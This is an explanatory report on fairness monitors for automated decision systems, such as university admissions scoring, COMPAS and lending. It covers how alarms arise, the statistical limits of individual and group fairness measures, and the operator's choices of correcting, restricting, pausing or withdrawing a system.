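# What to do when a fairness monitor finds violations: restricting, pausing or withdrawing an automated decision system

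## The choice an operator faces after an alarm

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that scores or recommends them for a human who decides. Banks use such systems for loan applications, employers for job candidates, and public agencies for benefit claims. A fairness monitor checks the system's decisions while it is in use and measures how far they depart from a stated standard of fairness. It raises an alarm when a single case or a difference between groups crosses its limit. An alarm is evidence of unfairness but does not establish it. The operator then has to decide whether to correct one decision, change the software, restrict its use, or stop using it.

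### Three alarms among 4,096 applicants

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed one such monitor and worked through its use in a hypothetical case. A large university has 4,096 applicants for its doctoral programme in computer science. A scoring system rates each applicant on their last university's place in an official ranking, their grade point average and their standardised test result. An employee called Unica oversees the scores and immediately rejects anyone below a fixed threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the score. For each applicant, the monitor helps her check by searching for an imaginary counterpart with a similar file but a very different score. It raises an alarm for three applicants.

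Alexa's score is low enough for rejection. Her counterpart differs from her only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers, yet he scores far higher, high enough to stay in. Unica does some research and learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of his. She now has an unfair score and a possible case of racial discrimination. The example ends there, but Unica's instructions imply that she cannot reject Alexa based on the faulty score and has to judge the application herself.

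John has an average score, which would be enough to put him through to the next round, while his counterpart scores much lower. Unica reads John's file and sees that he attended an infamous online university, had a grade point average of 1.8 and scored 13 per cent on a test. She concludes that the system overrated him and rejects him.

Eugene has a top score and his counterpart an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high as well, but an average score would also have kept him in, so she changes nothing. (This is fine as long as the score's only job is to clear the threshold. If a committee later ranked the remaining applicants by score, Eugene's inflated one would push somebody else down the list.)

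As a general rule, Biewer and colleagues say that if the monitor finds only a few problem cases in a large and varied set of applicants, the overseer should give those cases individual attention. If it finds many, or if some are especially worrying or form a worrying pattern, she should make sure nobody uses the system until the reason is clear. If the system is systematically unfair, meaning that the unfairness comes from how it works or how people use it and so will recur, it should "arguably" be removed from the decision process altogether. If the trouble affects only some uses, such as decisions about one particular group, restricting the system may be enough. Significant findings should go back to the developers or deployers.

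This advice seems sound, but the rule doesn't define "a few" or "many". Most people would call three alarms in 4,096, about 0.07 per cent, a few, but it is unclear whether 40 or 400 would count as many. Alexa's alarm also fits two parts of the rule. It is a single case, so it calls for individual attention, but its cause, the way the system treats her university, could disadvantage every later applicant from there. There may be only one alarm of this kind because only one such person applied this year.

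The authors do not weigh the downsides of stopping either. If Unica takes the system out of use, the university needs a fallback process for making the decisions. Here that presumably means people reading 4,096 files, and the authors call manual checking tedious and error-prone. Human readers can be unfair too, and the monitor does not check them.

Biewer and colleagues call their case a toy example and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use. It checks only for unfairness to individuals that arises inside the system, not for unfairness between groups or from other sources. Their rule is therefore best read as a sketch of the options that still needs thresholds and an account of each option's drawbacks.

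### Five responses

An operator, meaning any organisation responsible for a system, has five basic responses. The table orders them by how much of the system's work each one stops.

| Response | What it could mean in the admissions case | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the case | Unica sets aside Alexa's score and judges her application herself | The whole system, unchanged |
| Correct the system | Developers change how the university ranking feeds into the score | The whole system, in a new version once it is ready |
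| Restrict | Staff assess applicants from the affected universities, or the score no longer triggers rejections | The system, for the remaining cases or as advice only |
| Pause | Nobody uses the scores while the university investigates | The fallback, with the system due back if the cause turns up and someone can fix it |
| Withdraw | The university gives up the scoring system for good | The fallback, or a replacement |

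Severity in this sense does not reliably predict how well a response works. Correcting Alexa's case is Unica's mildest response, but it leaves the fault in place for the next applicant from the same university. Correcting the system addresses the cause, but repairs take time, and the old version keeps scoring people in the meantime unless the operator also restricts or pauses it. Operators therefore often combine responses. Changing or stopping a system does not by itself help the people it has already rejected.

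*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of how organisations responded to real AI incidents, has a single subcategory for actions that restrict, pause or limit a system in particular contexts, regions or sectors. Keeping restriction and pause separate helps an operator decide what to do after an alarm, because a pause demands much more of the fallback. Staff have to take over all of the cases, perhaps overnight, rather than only some of them.

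Everyday words can mislead here as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to read medical scans. The clinical lead "suspends" the software for the conditions where it has made errors, and a committee limits it to certain patient groups. Both are restrictions as the table defines them, because the software still reads all other scans.

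### Who is in a position to act

Biewer and colleagues make Unica responsible for noticing the problem, judging how serious it is and making sure that the university stops using the system. An employee who screens applications probably could not make the university stop using it.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except in purely personal activity, so the university is the deployer. If it bought the scoring system from a company, that company is the provider. If the university built the system and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider.

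Unica is the overseer, who watches the system's results and may override them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the decisions. Oversight by someone who could see Alexa's alarm but had no time to look up her university would not meet that standard.

The division of labour matters because each role can carry out only some of the responses. An overseer can correct a case. The deployer can restrict, pause or withdraw its own use of the system. Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes, directs deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Usually only the provider can change the scoring model. But the provider cannot fix everything. The European Parliament and Council's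 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes in its preamble that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. The threshold in the admissions case is a likely source of such bias, if the university set it.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined employer whose software rates recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit. The software first transcribes what applicants say. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the rating. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, and can ignore a rating and assess the person herself. A technician watches the figures for whole groups and can stop the software. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness problem, and can also stop the software.

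In this arrangement, the person who sees the individual cases cannot stop the software, and the people who can stop it depend on her reports or on aggregate figures. Gaube and colleagues worked through the example and found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They also list what makes people hesitate to intervene: the effort, the money, the damage to reputation, and the chance that intervening is a mistake.

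The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The deployer still has to decide whether Unica may press the button on her own, and after how many cases like Alexa's.

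### Fair by which standard?

So far "unfair" has meant whatever the monitor measures. But monitors apply different standards, so the same decisions can pass one and fail another.

Unica's monitor checks individual fairness, the standard that similar people receive similar results. The modern formal version comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and require that the results for any two people differ by no more than the people do. Biewer and colleagues loosen this a little. Write $d_{in}$ for the distance between two files, $d_{out}$ for the distance between two scores, and $P(i)$ for the score the system gives to file $i$. Their condition is

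$$d_{out}(P(i), P(i')) \le f(d_{in}(i, i'))$$

where $i$ is a real applicant, $i'$ is any file the system could receive, and $f$ is a function, chosen in advance, that fixes how large a difference in scores is acceptable for a given difference in files.

The choice of $f$ can determine whether a difference in scores counts as a violation. In another toy example from the same paper, two job candidates have identical marks except for skills, where one has 0.20 and the other 0.13. Their files are about 0.03 apart on the paper's distance measure, and at that distance the paper's $f$ lets the scores differ by about 0.13. The system scores the candidates 0.67 and 0.49, a difference of 0.18, which exceeds the limit. But if $f$ is instead 6.7 times the distance between the files, the limit becomes 0.21 and the same scores are acceptable.

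Group fairness is the standard that results or error rates do not differ too much between groups. Two measures of it will come up repeatedly:

- **Demographic parity** compares how often each group gets the favourable result. It holds if the two rates are equal, or at least within a chosen limit of each other.
- **Equalised odds** compares the groups separately among people who turn out to merit the favourable result and among people who do not. It holds if the groups' rates match, within the limit, in both comparisons. In technical terms, the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

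*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, and its definitions of both require exact equality. A monitor in practical use has to allow some difference, so *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) writes each measure as a gap between two rates, and its tool raises an alarm as soon as the gap exceeds a limit that the user sets.

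Suppose two groups of 100 people apply to the doctoral programme, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would succeed if admitted. The invented figures below show what two systems might do with these 200 people.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | | | |
| Selected, of all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 points |
| Selected, of those who would succeed | 48 of 60 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 30 points |
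| Selected, of those who would not | 2 of 40 (5%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 45 points |
| **System 2** | | | |
| Selected, of all applicants | 52 of 100 (52%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | 21 points |
| Selected, of those who would succeed | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 points |
| Selected, of those who would not | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 0 points |

With a limit of 10 points, System 1 passes on demographic parity and fails on equalised odds, while System 2 does the reverse. System 1 picks carefully within group A but does no better than chance within group B. Hardt and colleagues warn that something like this can happen by itself when a system has had little or no data on one group to learn from.

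Hardt and colleagues would object to System 1 because demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. Here, a perfect predictor would pick exactly the 60 and the 30, which would show a gap of 30 points. Equalised odds, however, accepts the record of who succeeds without question. If group B does worse because supervisors neglect its students, System 2 passes that injustice on and the monitor raises no alarm. Biewer and colleagues, drawing on legal scholarship, describe this as a choice between measures that accept past outcomes as the benchmark and measures that do not.

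A system can also satisfy group fairness without satisfying individual fairness, or vice versa. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example in which men and women have the same selection rate, 0.33, but some similar candidates get different results. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that a system can treat similar students alike and still produce unequal results for groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that, roughly, individual fairness guarantees equal rates only if the two groups, taken as a whole, are already alike on the chosen measure of similarity.

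A monitor can check demographic parity as soon as the decisions are in, but it has to wait for outcomes before it can check equalised odds. The wait can be long, and for a rejected doctoral applicant the outcome never arrives. When Baumeister and colleagues ran their tool on data from COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the monitor needed records of whether each person reoffended within two years.

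So someone has to choose the standard and the limit before an alarm can mean anything. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure of similarity to be public and open to challenge, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Biewer and colleagues call the choice of suitable settings an open research problem. Choosing after the alarm is the worst option, because a university running System 2 could make the alarm disappear by switching its monitor from demographic parity to equalised odds, while still selecting the same 83 people.

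## What an alarm shows and what it leaves open

How much an alarm shows depends on how the monitor makes its measurement. Unica's monitor produces two specific files that anyone can check. A monitor for group fairness estimates rates from the decisions so far, and these estimates can be quite inaccurate, especially early on.

### Searching for a counterpart

Biewer and colleagues call a system *func-fair* if it meets their condition from the previous section for every applicant. Checking this directly would mean comparing each applicant with every file the system could receive, which is usually far too many. Their monitor searches instead. For each comparison it computes a fairness score,

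$$F = f(d_{in}) - d_{out}$$

which is the permitted difference between the two results minus the actual difference. If $F$ is below zero, the system has broken the standard. The search for one applicant runs as follows:

1. The monitor starts with a copy of the applicant's own file.
2. It alters the copy to make a synthetic applicant, has the system score it, and computes $F$.
3. If $F$ has fallen, the monitor carries on from the new file. If $F$ has risen, it may still carry on from there, so that it does not get stuck, but the larger the rise, the less likely this is.
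4. When time runs out, it reports the lowest $F$ it has found, together with the synthetic applicant who produced it.

The monitor then divides $F$ by the permitted difference, so that an overseer can compare applicants. The result is 1 if the two files get the same score and 0 if their scores differ by exactly the permitted amount. A result of −1 means that the scores are twice as far apart as the standard permits, and −2 means that they are three times as far apart.

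The toy hiring example from the previous section shows the arithmetic. The real candidate has a skills mark of 0.20, and the paper gives two versions of the scoring system. In both, the score jumps up when the skills mark passes a certain point, but the jump is much bigger in the second version.

| | Small jump | Large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's skills mark | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Distance between the files | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
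| Permitted difference in scores | 0.001 + 8 × 0.0045 = 0.037 | 0.001 + 4 × 0.0313 = 0.126 |
| Actual difference in scores | 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03 | 0.67 − 0.49 = 0.18 |
| $F$ | 0.007 | −0.054 |
| $F$ divided by the permitted difference | 0.18 | −0.43 |

The multiplier is 8 for very similar files and 4 for somewhat less similar ones, a choice meant to tolerate small jumps but not large ones. In the second version, the scores are 1.43 times as far apart as the standard allows, so the monitor raises an alarm.

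### What the sign of the score proves

A negative score from the monitor proves that the system broke the chosen standard, because the monitor has found two files that the system treats too differently. Anyone with access to the system can score the two files again to check. The proof holds only if the system gives the same file the same score every time, as the definition assumes. If scores vary from run to run, the difference between two files might be noise.

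An alarm proves only that the system violated the chosen standard. With the looser $f$ from the previous section, the same pair would raise no alarm. Biewer and colleagues also point out that there can be a good reason to treat two similar files differently, and that not all unfair treatment is discrimination in the legal sense. They therefore want a person to judge each alarm.

A positive score means only that the monitor found no breach before time ran out, and a longer search might have found one. Biewer and colleagues warn that the tool's design should not give overseers the impression that the system is proven fair to someone. The three alarms among 4,096 applicants are therefore a minimum, and a university could get fewer alarms by cutting the search time, without making the system any fairer.

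Some alarms fit the definition of a violation but are still misleading. The search can use any file that the system could receive, including files that no real person could have. Suppose hiring software reads age and years of work experience, and the monitor compares a 22-year-old who has four years of experience with a synthetic 22-year-old who has twelve. The software can produce odd results for the synthetic file because its training data probably contained nothing similar. The monitor would then report a breach even if the system treats the applicant like every real person who resembles her.

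Biewer and colleagues deliberately accept some alarms about implausible people rather than miss real unfairness, and they expect a competent overseer to recognise those alarms. That seems reasonable for three alarms, but with three hundred I would expect an overseer to start dismissing alarms out of habit.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that compares each new case only with earlier ones, not with invented people. It raises an alarm if two cases are within a fixed distance of each other but their results are too far apart, and it lists every earlier case that conflicts with the new one so that experts can examine them. Every alarm therefore concerns real people, at least one of whom may have received the wrong result.

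Biewer and colleagues object that this kind of comparison depends on luck. It would catch the unfairness to Alexa only if someone from the lower-ranked university with a similar file had also applied. Gupta and colleagues prove that a run without alarms does not show that the system is fair in general, because the files that would expose unfairness may never have come in. The comparison also requires the operator to keep all past decisions, whereas a monitor for group fairness needs only a few running counts.

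### Group monitors and their margins of error

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as coin tosses, where heads could stand for a favourable result. A monitor can count the share of tosses that came up heads, but it can only estimate the coin's bias, meaning its chance of coming up heads.

System 2 from the previous section selected 52 of 100 applicants from group A and 31 of 100 from group B, a gap of 21 percentage points. An operator who is thinking about stopping the system also needs to know whether to expect a similar gap among the next 200 applicants, which is less certain than the gap already observed.

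A monitor can express this uncertainty by putting a margin of error around each group's running rate. If the underlying rate stays fixed, Cano and colleagues give two possible margins after $t$ decisions:

$$\varepsilon_{each} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}} \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_{all} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\ln\left(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}\right) + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{t}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of error that the operator accepts, say 5 per cent. With $\varepsilon_{each}$, the interval has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate at any given moment. With $\varepsilon_{all}$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the interval contains the true rate at every moment, from the start of monitoring onwards. The authors call these guarantees pointwise and uniform soundness. The uniform guarantee is stronger, so it needs wider intervals:

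| Decisions about the group | Margin, reliable at each moment | Margin, reliable at all moments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±28.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

A monitor can combine the intervals for two groups to get an interval for the gap between them. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, split the accepted chance of error between the two intervals and add their margins. For System 2, even the narrower kind of margin then gives a gap of 21 points plus or minus 30, which is too wide to be useful. These formulas give wide intervals because they have to hold whatever the true rates are. A textbook 95 per cent interval for the same data runs from about 8 to 34 points, which is good evidence of some gap but doesn't establish that the gap exceeds a limit of 10 points.

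If the two rates stayed at 52 and 31 per cent, the interval that is reliable at any single moment would lie entirely above the 10-point limit after about 725 decisions per group. The interval that is reliable at all moments at once would need about 3,300 decisions per group to do so.

The right interval depends on how the operator uses the monitor. For a single check on a date fixed in advance, the narrower, pointwise interval is enough. But most monitors run continuously and raise an alarm the first time something crosses the limit. Over a long enough run, a pointwise interval will almost surely miss the true value at some point, and this kind of alarm tends to fire at such moments. The uniform interval protects against this, but the system will decide about many more people before the alarm.

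Both margins can fail if the underlying rate changes. Cano and colleagues imagine a process that alternates, for long stretches, between a coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads and one with a 10 per cent chance. In the long run, half of the tosses are heads, but a monitor designed for a single coin would wrongly report a long-run bias, with high confidence, after the first stretch. However, if a lender favoured one group for a year and the other group the next, the people it turned down in the first year would still consider the alarm correct.

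Henzinger and colleagues allow for such stretches by widening the interval according to the process's mixing time, roughly the time until its starting point no longer matters. For a simple rate and a mixing time of $\tau$ steps, their pointwise margin is $3\sqrt{\tau}$ times $\varepsilon_{each}$. The monitor therefore needs $9\tau$ times as many observations for the same precision, and the operator has to know an upper bound on $\tau$ beforehand.

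### FairMon and alarms based on few cases

FairMon, the tool by Baumeister and colleagues, lets users write the condition for an alarm in one line. For demographic parity it looks like this:

```
trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε
```

Here `a` is the favourable decision, `g` is membership of one group, `¬g` covers everyone else, and `ε` is the limit. The tool calculates both rates from all decisions so far, or from a recent period if the user prefers. The condition has no margin of error.

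In a test on past records from COMPAS, with equalised odds as the standard and a limit of 10 points, the tool flagged violations in the true positive rates. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same records, describes how long this takes. Its monitor received screenings from Broward County, Florida, in date order, as if it had been running at the time. For the first two years it could give no verdict, because the outcomes were not final yet. After that it took less than a month to establish a violation, and the gap between Black and white defendants stayed far above the limit.

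The paper argues that the two years matter comparatively little because courts use such tools for a long time. I think this gives them too little weight, since the monitor could not help anyone COMPAS scored during those years.

They also connected FairMon to the EU database in which large online platforms must explain their moderation decisions. They compared how often the Google Play Store's moderation was automated in different languages in December 2025. The automated share was above 90 per cent all month for Italian and English content. For German content, it fluctuated, often dropping below 80 per cent and coming close to 100 per cent at weekends.

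The authors suggest that how Google moderates content, and so perhaps how well, depends on the language and the day of the week. But the measure covers only how Google made the decisions, not whether they were right or whether German speakers gain or lose when a person reviews the content. The weekend pattern may reflect staff working hours, which Google could easily check.

A condition without a margin of error can also set off an alarm after very few cases. If a company accepts the first man who applies and rejects the first woman, the gap is 100 points. FairMon therefore lets users add a prior, meaning an initial guess at each rate, and a weight for it:

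$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{favourable decisions} + \text{prior} \times \text{weight}}{\text{all decisions} + \text{weight}}$$

With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 24, hiring the first man moves the estimate for men to 13/25, or 52 per cent, and rejecting the first woman moves the estimate for women to 12/25, or 48 per cent, leaving a gap of 4 percentage points. Baumeister and colleagues used these settings in a simulation with a limit of 10 points. A company that hired men and women at the same rate set off no alarms, while one that hired 50 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women set them off constantly from about time point 85.

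The prior also hides real gaps for a while. With a weight of 100, the weight used for COMPAS, a true gap of 12 points would on average take 500 decisions per group to show up as a gap of 10 points.

The number of alarms depends heavily on the settings. The same study simulated several ways of handing out seminar places, with 2,000 scenarios for each and a limit of 10 points. Random allocation set off about 6 times as many alarms as a method that balances the sexes when the weight was 30, and 187 times as many when it was 80. A lasting gap also sets off repeated alarms, so the number of alarms does not measure how many people the system treated unfairly.

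Other products account for the margin of error before raising an alarm. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates its bias measures for each scheduled period and alerts the user when the confidence interval for that period falls outside an allowed range. This should prevent most alarms based on a few cases, but a small, steady gap may never be clear enough in any one period to trigger an alarm.

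### Outcomes that nobody sees

COMPAS outcomes arrive late, but a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, a problem researchers call selective labels. It is especially serious for equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that compares people who merit the favourable result. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that if a lender measures equal opportunity only among the people it accepted, the gap is always zero. Everyone in those data got a loan, so the acceptance rate among good borrowers is 100 per cent in both groups. The monitor would raise no alarm even if the lender rejected all but one of the good borrowers in one group.

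Much of the research avoids the problem by assuming that outcomes are observed whatever the decision. In the standard set-up that Cano and colleagues describe, the bank finds out whether a person would repay even if it refuses the loan.

A lender can use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model's errors affect the fairness measure. Suppose the lender wants to compare how often its decisions are right in each group. It rejects 60 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A, and in both groups the model's estimate of the share of rejected people who would have repaid is 10 percentage points too low. This makes the rejections look more justified than they were. By the formula of Valdrighi and colleagues, the error adds 6 points to the apparent accuracy for group B but only 2 points for group A. An error of the same size in both groups can therefore hide a 4-point gap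 in accuracy.

They also show that, for this measure, the true gap is guaranteed to be at most 10 points if the measured gap and the distortion from the predictions are each at most 5 points. The lender can't observe that distortion directly, so it has to bound it using the people it accepted.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) more cautiously considers every pattern of missing outcomes that the assumptions allow, which gives a range instead of a single number. Demographic parity avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but it can't show whether a gap reflects a difference in who would have repaid.

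### Missing group data

A group monitor also requires data on who belongs to which group. Most institutions that carry out fairness audits lack complete data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some institutions never collected it, others have inconsistent records, and some people prefer not to answer.

When group membership is unknown, operators often infer it from other information. If the guesses are often wrong, the measured gap tends to be smaller than the real one. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the operator assigns a random 20 per cent of each group to the other. The measured rates are then 46 and 34 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 20, so a monitor with a limit of 15 points raises no alarm.

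Wrong guesses can also create a gap where there is none. For example, if the method tends to assign people from poor areas to group B, and the system approves fewer people from poor areas, group B will seem to do worse even if the real groups have equal approval rates. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that using inferred race can have both effects. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, also concludes that weak stand-ins can lead to over- or underestimates of bias.

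Sometimes the group data exist only in a separate source, such as public statistics. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes how to work out every combination of the data that fits both sources, which again gives a range of possible gaps. If the whole range is above the limit, the operator can take the alarm seriously without knowing each person's group.

### Unfairness outside the system

Unica's monitor covers only the system. Biewer and colleagues list four other places where unfairness can enter a decision: the world, the input data, the way people read the system's output, and the final decision. The monitor doesn't detect whether a standardised test underrates some applicants, or whether Unica is biased against someone with a fair score.

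An alarm can also be correct when the decision itself is fair. Biewer and colleagues imagine an applicant with an excellent CV whom the system marks down for their age. The alarm is correct, but rejecting the applicant is still fair because they are known to have forged their diploma. The fault in the system remains a problem for other applicants.

A group monitor checks whatever results the operator feeds into it. If those results are final decisions, a gap between groups may come from the software or from the staff. Running the same comparison on the software's scores can help tell which.

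A system's decisions can also change the world it operates in. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, describe a bank that lends to eligible people in two groups at equal rates. If more borrowers in the poorer group then default, that group's average credit score falls further. A monitor that tracks only lending rates would miss this harm. Their monitor tracks the gap in average credit scores over time, but it must be given the amount by which each repayment or default changes a score.

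### Checking an alarm

Before treating an alarm as real, the operator should go through these checks, most of which are quick:

1. Score the files again and compare them with the original documents. A mistyped grade can cause an alarm that has nothing to do with the scoring model.
2. For an individual alarm, ask whether the counterpart could exist, and look for real applicants who resemble them. It also helps to change one entry at a time. If Unica moves Alexa's university down the ranking place by place, she can see whether the score jumps at one university or at many.
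3. For a group alarm, count the decisions in each group and calculate an interval. For equalised odds, only people with known outcomes count.
4. Find out whether anyone has recently changed the standard, the limit, the prior or the search time.
5. Where outcomes or group data are missing, repeat the calculation with the most and the least favourable assumptions that are still realistic. If the gap exceeds the limit both times, the missing data do not explain it.
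6. Compare like with like. Suppose one department admits 60 per cent of all applicants and another 20 per cent, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 80 of 100 women to the second, the university admits 52 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women. Baumeister and colleagues mention this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, as a reason to compare people within departments. The operator should decide in advance which factors are legitimate, because with enough of them almost any gap will disappear.

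Often the data can't settle the matter yet. Even then, the operator should keep the alarm on record while more decisions come in. The person concerned shouldn't have to wait for all six checks. Unica can read Alexa's application today, whatever the cause of the low score turns out to be.

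## When repeated alarms amount to systematic unfairness

An operator who keeps an alarm on record and waits for more decisions will often see the same alarm again. The repeat is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because next week's test uses nearly all of this week's decisions plus a few new ones. A gap that arose by chance can therefore keep setting off alarms for a long time.

An operator can confirm some faults after a single alarm. If the software always gives the same file the same score, Unica can enter Alexa's university in other applicants' files and see whether their scores drop too. If they do, the fault will recur. A gap between groups is harder to confirm because it doesn't show up in any single file. The operator has to work out whether a fair system could have produced the gap by chance.

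### Testing again and again

A common convention is to call a gap real if a fair system would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent only if the operator tests once. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) worked out what happens if someone tests again whenever new data arrive and stops at the first significant result. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* has a table of the resulting false-alarm rates:

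| Number of looks | Continuous measurements | One yes-or-no result per look |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The middle column is a reasonable guide for a monitor that tests after each new batch of decisions. The rates on the right start lower because the first five looks can't produce an alarm. Even five identical results in a row have a 6 per cent chance of occurring. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the yes-or-no case 10,000 times and got similar rates, such as 17.3 per cent after 50 looks.

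The false-alarm rate keeps rising as tests are repeated. *Sequential Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, cites a figure of 53 per cent after 1,000 tests from Armitage and colleagues. An operator who tests daily would reach 1,000 tests in under three years.

One remedy is to use a stricter test at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a significance level of 1.07 per cent each have a combined false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. That suits a clinical trial, which has an end date, but is less suited to a monitor that may run for as long as the system does.

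### Betting against the system

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the operator looks. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. If she gets rich, the system probably is. In the simplest version, the game goes like this:

1. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one about a person from group A and one about a person from group B, she chooses a bet $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. A positive bet means that she expects group A to do better. She can use all earlier decisions to choose it, but not the two she is betting on.
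3. The decisions come in. Let $a$ be 1 if the system approves the person from group A and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the same for group B. The sceptic multiplies her wealth by $1 + \lambda(a - b)$.
4. If her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts, the operator concludes that the system is unfair. For a 5 per cent test, this limit is 20. Otherwise the game goes on.

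After $t$ pairs, her wealth is therefore

$$K_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (a_i - b_i)\bigr)$$

and the stopping rule is $K_t \ge 1/\alpha$.

If both groups have the same approval rate, the difference $a - b$ is zero on average, so each bet is fair and her expected wealth stays at 1. If she plans to quit as soon as she has 20, her expected wealth is still at most 1, because quitting early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one. Since her wealth is never negative, a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 would make her expected wealth at least 2, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, and it covers the whole run of the game, so the operator can check after every pair and stop at any time.

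Suppose the system approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. In 30 per cent of pairs it approves only the person from group A, in 20 per cent only the person from group B, and in the rest it treats both alike. The best constant bet is then $\lambda = 0.2$, which multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.2 when she wins and by 0.8 when she loses. The logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

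$$0.3 \ln 1.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.010$$

per pair. To reach 20 she needs a total growth of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 300 pairs. With exactly 90 wins and 60 losses in 300 pairs, she would have $1.2^{90} \times 0.8^{60} \approx 20.5$. Luck matters a lot, though, and some runs will take half as long or more than twice as long.

The right size of bet depends on the gap between the groups' approval rates. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sceptic's wealth would shrink in a typical long run even though the system favours group A. Each loss would halve her wealth and take about 1.7 wins to recover, but she gets only 1.5 wins for every loss. The bet of 0.2 would fail in the same way if the approval rates were 60 and 58 per cent. Since nobody knows the rates beforehand, Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and use a standard learning rule to adjust its size and the group it backs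 after each pair. This adjustment takes time, so a real test will usually need more pairs than one with the ideal bet.

Real applicants don't arrive in pairs either. If several people from group A apply before the next one from group B, the sceptic waits for the group B applicant and then uses the average result for the group A applicants.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance, using models that were less likely to recognise deserving cases in one group. The gap between groups was about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data. They compared the betting test with a conventional test run on one batch of data after another. With the same significance level for every batch, the conventional test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50 per cent. Halving the level with each new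 batch made it slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The number of pairs needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. When approval rates are near 50 per cent, a 5 per cent test with the ideal bet needs roughly 3 divided by the square of the gap pairs. The last column below shows how many more people from group B the system has rejected by then than it would have at group A's approval rate.

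| Approval rates | Best bet | Growth per pair | Pairs needed | Extra rejections by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.38 | 0.039 | 76 | 15 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.010 | 300 | 30 |
| 60% and 55% | 0.10 | 0.0026 | 1,170 | 59 |
| 60% and 58% | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 7,200 | 145 |

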